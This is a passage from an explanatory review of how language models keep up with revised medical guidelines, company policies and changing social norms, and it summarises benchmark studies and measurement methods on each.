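|---|---|---|---|---|
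| Text | One official version at a time | Published versions, often from several bodies | The organisation's own documents | Usually none |
| Date of change | Commencement date | Publication date, though practice may follow later | Whatever date the organisation sets | A period of years that differs between groups |
| Who settles doubts | Courts | The issuing body, for its own guidance only | The organisation | Nobody |

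### A guideline on either side of the cutoff

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a medical society or health authority bases on a review of the research. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that guidelines can become outdated in the years between revisions, and that doctors often have sound reasons to depart from them, such as a patient's other illnesses. An answer that differs from the newest guideline is therefore not always wrong. But each version of a guideline has a date, so researchers can test models on what changed between versions, as they do with amended statutes.

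*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, compared the 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. The study turned the changed recommendations into 363 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data reaches past June 2023, all scored close to or above 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did significantly worse.

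The study concludes that the age of the training data explains the gap better than model size does. Every model received the same questions, prompt and settings, and the pattern appeared in both OpenAI's and Meta's models, so it isn't specific to one company. GPT-5 also had little or no advantage over the older GPT-4o, though their scores were so high that there was little room for a difference.

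None of this fully separates the effect of the cutoff from that of model quality, because the models with later cutoffs are also more capable. Llama 3.3, for example, has five times as many parameters as the Llama 2 model. Researchers could compare the models on recommendations that had stayed the same. If the older models also did worse on these, quality would be part of the explanation. Researchers could also sort the changed recommendations by date. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, so its answers should reflect changes made before then but not those made in 2023. This compares one model with itself, which holds quality roughly constant.

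### Verdicts that changed years before the cutoff

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, covered far more of medicine. They built 16,501 questions from reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 by Cochrane, an organisation that pools studies on a medical question and updates its conclusions as new studies appear. Each question has three possible verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information.

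Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the 512 whose verdict had changed form a separate test, MedChangeQA. One question is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted better studies before deciding. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little.

Eight models answered from memory, and 32% to 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but this evidence is weak because a model choosing among the three verdicts at random would pick the outdated one 33% of the time. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the latest verdicts better than the old ones.

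The results by year are more convincing. On the full set of questions, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year. The researchers put the models' cutoffs in 2023, so a cutoff could explain a drop in the last year or two but not one that starts in 2017. OLMo 2's training data is public, and the titles of older reviews appear in it more often than those of newer ones. Old copies of Wikipedia articles likewise outnumber new ones.

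*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with guidelines. Each of its 721 questions offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

This seems to contradict the COVID-19 study, but the subject may explain the difference. Doctors and journalists wrote about COVID-19 treatments constantly, so even a few months of extra training data would contain a lot about new advice. It may take years for people to write as much about a revised guideline on a rarer illness.

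In Guan and colleagues' test, as in earlier ones, a low score may partly reflect refusals. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each chose the current recommendation about 71% of the time, and GPT-4o only 45%. But GPT-4o answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions, and it was right on 71% of the rest. It may have declined the hardest questions, so the 71% doesn't prove that it could have answered as many correctly as the other two models.

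Someone reviewing a past treatment needs the advice that applied at the time. When Guan and colleagues asked models for the recommendation in an earlier guideline, the models were between a quarter and just over half as accurate as they were on current guidance. Their mistake was similar to the newer-law error they made with China's Civil Code.

Search tools helped only partly. One set of tools raised GPT-5's score on historical guidance from 38% to 52%. Another raised it to 44% but lowered its score on current guidance from 80% to 77%. In one case, the model answered wrongly even though the tools had retrieved the right guideline, perhaps because they had also retrieved conflicting pages.

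### Applying a revised guideline in full

A model can leave out part of a change even when it is given the new guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revised recommendations and gave 14 models the old version of each, together with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 then graded each answer on whether it recognised the change, was clinically correct and included the whole revision.

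| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Most of the incomplete answers did not contain outdated content. Qwen3 4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. Common errors included omitting a condition or giving the wrong strength of recommendation. A summary can easily lose such details, for example when a guideline changes from "recommend" to "consider" or extends a treatment to more patients. Outdated content was most common for changes like these, at just under 11%, compared with 3% when the guideline added something new.

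Telling Qwen3 4B to prioritise the updated evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness by 2.4 percentage points, but did not clearly change how often the model included the whole revision.

Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers and judged 144 to be incomplete. They considered 61 of these clinically wrong as well and the other 83 still acceptable, so the last column of the table overstates the danger to patients. GPT-5 also helped build the test, but the clinicians found an even larger gap between recognising a revision and including all of it.

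The answer keys of medical benchmarks also go out of date. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 4B on current cancer guidelines. On lung cancer, the model's score rose from 45% to 58% on their own test, which uses current standards, but fell from 33% to 23% on an older benchmark whose answers are largely outdated. On liver cancer, where the guideline had not changed, the same training raised the model's score on the older benchmark from 63% to 82%.

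An operator who saw only the results on the outdated lung cancer questions would have rejected a useful update. But a low score on those questions doesn't prove that a model is current. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored above 80% on them and were also among the best on the new test.

Operators can handle guidelines much as they do statutes, by storing each version with its dates and retrieving the right one. Each record also needs the issuing body and the country, because two current guidelines can disagree. The software should prompt the user for the patient's location if the user hasn't given it.

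### Revised company policies

A company's assistant may apply rules on refunds, leave or baggage that appear in no public document. The company can put these rules in the prompt or train the model to follow them even when they are not in the prompt. Training saves money when policies are long, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that they can reach about 50,000 tokens.

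The drawback appears when the policy changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues generated artificial policies with nested conditions and trained Qwen3 32B to follow each policy when given only its identifier. They then tested the trained model on new rules that overrode part of the policy or replaced all of it. The ranges below cover different amounts of training data.

| Model | Success when rules override part of the policy | Success when a new policy replaces it |
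|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the policy, reads it in the prompt | 53% | 53% |
| Trained on worked examples | 0% | 0–2% |
| Also trained on explanations and practice scenarios | 9–25% | 5–8% |

The scores count every failed task, so they don't show how often the model applied the old rule. The tasks were also hard, since the untrained model failed almost half of them, but the trained models did far worse. More worked examples did not help the model in the second row. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) includes a similar test for policies that involve images, and its training method handled new rules better than the alternatives did.

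A model's general training can also keep it from following a policy. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on moderating online posts under four sets of rules for different settings. The rules for shopping reviews prohibited insults in general, while those for an esports chat prohibited only some kinds, such as insults about gender.

Of the posts GPT-4.1 flagged as breaking the rules, 72% of the shopping reviews and 51% of the esports chat messages actually broke them. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even where the rules allow them.

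Part of the drop may occur because allowing general insults, the most common kind of violation in the posts, leaves fewer posts that break the rules. Even a moderator that flagged posts at random would then have lower precision. A fairer measure would be how often a model changes its decision on the same post when the rule changes.

These rules also vary by setting rather than by date, so the study shows only that a model may fail to follow a policy that conflicts with its training. None of these studies tracks a real company's policy from one dated version to the next.

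An operator can use a few dozen cases to test whether a model follows a new moderation policy. One design, based on the prompts in *Alignment Inertia* (2026), is to have the model moderate the cases with no policy, with a permissive one and with a restrictive one. If its decisions under a new policy stay close to those it makes with no policy, the new policy is having little effect.

### Why the operator can usually supply the policy

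Unlike users of public law, the operator holds the text of its policy and decides when a new version applies. It can replace the policy in the prompt on the day of the change, without waiting for a newer model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) recommends this approach for content moderation because it avoids retraining.

OpenAI has released two models for this purpose. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the developer supplies the policy each time the model classifies something, so the policy is easy to revise. The company's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers the models' performance.

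Replacing a policy's text doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the new version correctly. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that prompts alone are too unreliable to use without thorough testing. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even small changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on content the revision wasn't meant to affect.

*Case as Judge* offers an alternative that stores past cases labelled with their decisions. Software compares each new post with these cases, and each sufficiently similar case counts as a vote for its label. The operator changes the policy by relabelling the relevant cases. This avoids sensitivity to wording, but someone has to find every case the revision affects, and any they miss will still count as votes for the old rule.

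The company may also be unsure which version is current. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a developer has to write a support policy for an online shop from emails, case transcripts and copies of web pages. Some of these documents disagree, and a few rules are unwritten and known only to the manager. This is a simulation, so it doesn't show how often real companies have this problem. But a retrieval system that searched such an archive could easily return an old policy.

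A revised policy also needs a governing date. Suppose a shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 on 1 March, and a customer who bought a coat on 20 February wants to return it on 10 April, 49 days after the purchase. The return is valid under the old policy but too late under the new one. The shop has to decide which policy applies to earlier purchases and write that into the new one. The operator should also save each old version with the dates it was in force.

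### Values from the training period

Social conventions have no authoritative text. The argument that a model can freeze the values of its training period, often called *value lock-in*, entered the debate about language models in 2021. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) describes 21 risks, including that models perpetuate norms that exclude people. Its example is a model that assumes a family always consists of a father, a mother and a child.

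This problem can also develop over time, because people's views change while the model stays the same. If many people then rely on the model's advice, or later models are trained on its output, the old norm could last longer than it otherwise would, an effect known as lock-in.

The argument is plausible, but the strength of the effect is uncertain. Companies replace their models often, and operators can change the instructions in the meantime. But replacing a model doesn't remove the old norm from the training data.

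### Human answers age too

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, compared 11 models' judgments of 400 everyday rules with people's judgments. The rules came from sources such as advice columns and online confessions. For each rule, people and models estimated what share of people would agree, choosing one of five ranges from under 1% to over 90%.

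The score for each rule is the number of steps between the model's answer and the people's most common answer:

d = |mode(human answers) − model's answer|

The five ranges are numbered 0 to 4. If most people choose "75%–90%" (3) and the model chooses "over 90%" (4), the distance is 1. With the best prompt, the closest models were about half a step away on average.

The people gave their answers between November 2019 and May 2020, and the models gave theirs in August 2024. Galarnyk and colleagues list this gap as a limitation. This means a model can lose points for being up to date. If the most common human answer had moved from "75%–90%" to "50%" by 2024, a model that answered "50%" would be one step away from the old answers, while one that still gave the 2020 answer would get a perfect score.

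The study therefore can't show whether a model's view of conventions is outdated. Its measurements are also unstable. Adding descriptions of the five options to the prompt moved Llama 3.1 8B from 0.77 to 2.56 steps away on rules from the confessions. A change that large could easily hide the effect of a few years of social change.

A better test would use a survey that has asked the same questions in several years. For each year t, the researcher would calculate the average difference between the model's estimates and the survey results:

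D(t) = (1/n) Σ |mᵢ − sᵢ(t)|

Here mᵢ is the model's estimate of the percentage of people who accept practice i, and sᵢ(t) is the percentage in the survey from year t. The model's estimates best match the survey from the year with the smallest D. Cheng and colleagues similarly looked for the version of Wikipedia that a model predicted best.

| Practice (invented figures) | Survey in 2018 | Survey in 2024 | Model's estimate |
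|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| B | 55% | 65% | 58% |
| C | 70% | 72% | 70% |
| Average difference from the model | 2.7 points | 8.0 points | – |

This model fits 2018 better. It may be out of date, or it may reflect a group, such as older people, whose views in 2024 resemble those of the whole public in 2018. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher would need to compare the model with each age group in each year. Galarnyk and colleagues had only one round of human answers, so they could not estimate how many years a model lags behind.

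### Measuring moral change in dated text

Opinion surveys don't go back very far, but books do. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used them to estimate how the moral associations of words changed between 1800 and 2000. The method has four steps:

1. Sort a large collection of books by decade.
2. Compute an embedding for each word in each decade, and align the decades so that the embeddings are comparable.
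3. Average the embeddings of words with a known positive moral sense, and do the same for words with a negative one.
4. Measure how close the word of interest is to each average.

The last step turns distances into probabilities:

p(c | q) = exp(−‖q − m_c‖) / Σ exp(−‖q − m_k‖)

Here q is the word's embedding and m_c is the average for moral class c. A word at a distance of 1.0 from the positive average and 1.5 from the negative one has a 0.62 probability of being positive. When the researchers tested the method on words whose moral sense they already knew, it correctly classified 90% as positive or negative.

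Slavery is an example of a custom whose acceptance changed. In the early 1800s, the word's associations were on the border between virtue and vice. They then moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. The word *democracy* was first associated with subversion and later with fairness.

The method is too coarse to detect changes in norms within the lifetime of a language model. Xie and colleagues list *democracy* among the ten words that moved fastest towards a positive sense, at a rate of 0.00293 per decade. If that is a change in probability, it amounts to about six percentage points over two centuries and 0.06 points over two years. A developer could use the method to see which way a norm has moved over generations, but not to check whether a model has missed a recent change.

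A word can also change its meaning while attitudes stay the same. *Gay* came to mean "homosexual" only in the 1930s, so a graph of its moral associations partly reflects the change in meaning. Books also record the views of published writers, which may have differed from other people's.

### Whose convention is current?

Reclaimed slurs show why a date alone can't determine what is acceptable. A community may adopt an insult as a term of pride, but the same word may still be an attack when an outsider uses it or when it appears in a different sentence. Even if researchers could date the start of this change, a rule such as "acceptable since 2010" would be wrong for many speakers.

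*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested nine moderation systems on reclaimed and hostile uses of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned judged each use. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Only systems that receive their policy in the prompt could be steered, and adding definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. An update notice stating that a term "is now acceptable" would probably not fix these disagreements.

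Some conventions are also hard to write down. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which they follow but can't state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. An operator could give a model examples of an implicit norm, but would have no written rule to amend when the norm changes.

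Models also do not reflect all groups equally. Nine of the 11 models that Galarnyk and colleagues tested agreed most closely with people aged 18 to 29, and eight agreed most closely with those earning $75,000 to $100,000. All the participants lived in the United States. A model that seems to follow current norms may therefore be following the norms of particular groups in one country.

### Follow the change, describe it or hold steady?

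One reason for models to follow current social norms is that outdated ones cause harm. If a model still assumes that every family has a mother and a father, its forms and advice won't suit families that don't. Someone who asks how to address a letter wants a form of address the recipient will accept today, and an outdated one may cause offence. *Policy-as-Prompt* lists quick adaptation to changing social norms as an advantage of keeping rules in the prompt.

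It is hard to decide which changes a model should follow. A new usage may spread quickly online and disappear a year later, or one side of a political dispute may promote it while the other rejects it. Recent text comes mostly from people who write a lot, so a model trained to favour it could reflect their enthusiasm rather than general agreement. An organised campaign could also produce such text to influence the model.

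Leibo and colleagues argue that societies work despite lasting disagreement because they have ways of managing conflict, and that aligning AI with a single set of values may impose one group's values on others. This argument can support having a model describe disagreement over a term by explaining who uses it, who objects to it and how likely the model's information is to be current. Such explanations make answers longer, and they can make opinion look evenly split when only a fringe objects. They also don't help a moderation system that has to remove a post or leave it up.

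Keeping a model's social conventions fixed makes it predictable, and a school or a bank may prefer an assistant that doesn't change them with every new release. But keeping an old convention is also a choice, and it disadvantages the people the convention excludes.

How a model should handle a social convention depends largely on what the user needs. If a user asks what people think, the model should describe the range of views and give the country and period of each. If a user wants a letter written, the model can choose a form that few recipients would object to and mention an alternative if the choice matters. Where software has to make a decision, the operator should choose the rule openly, consult the people it affects and set a review date. The convention then becomes a written, dated organisational policy that the operator can test.
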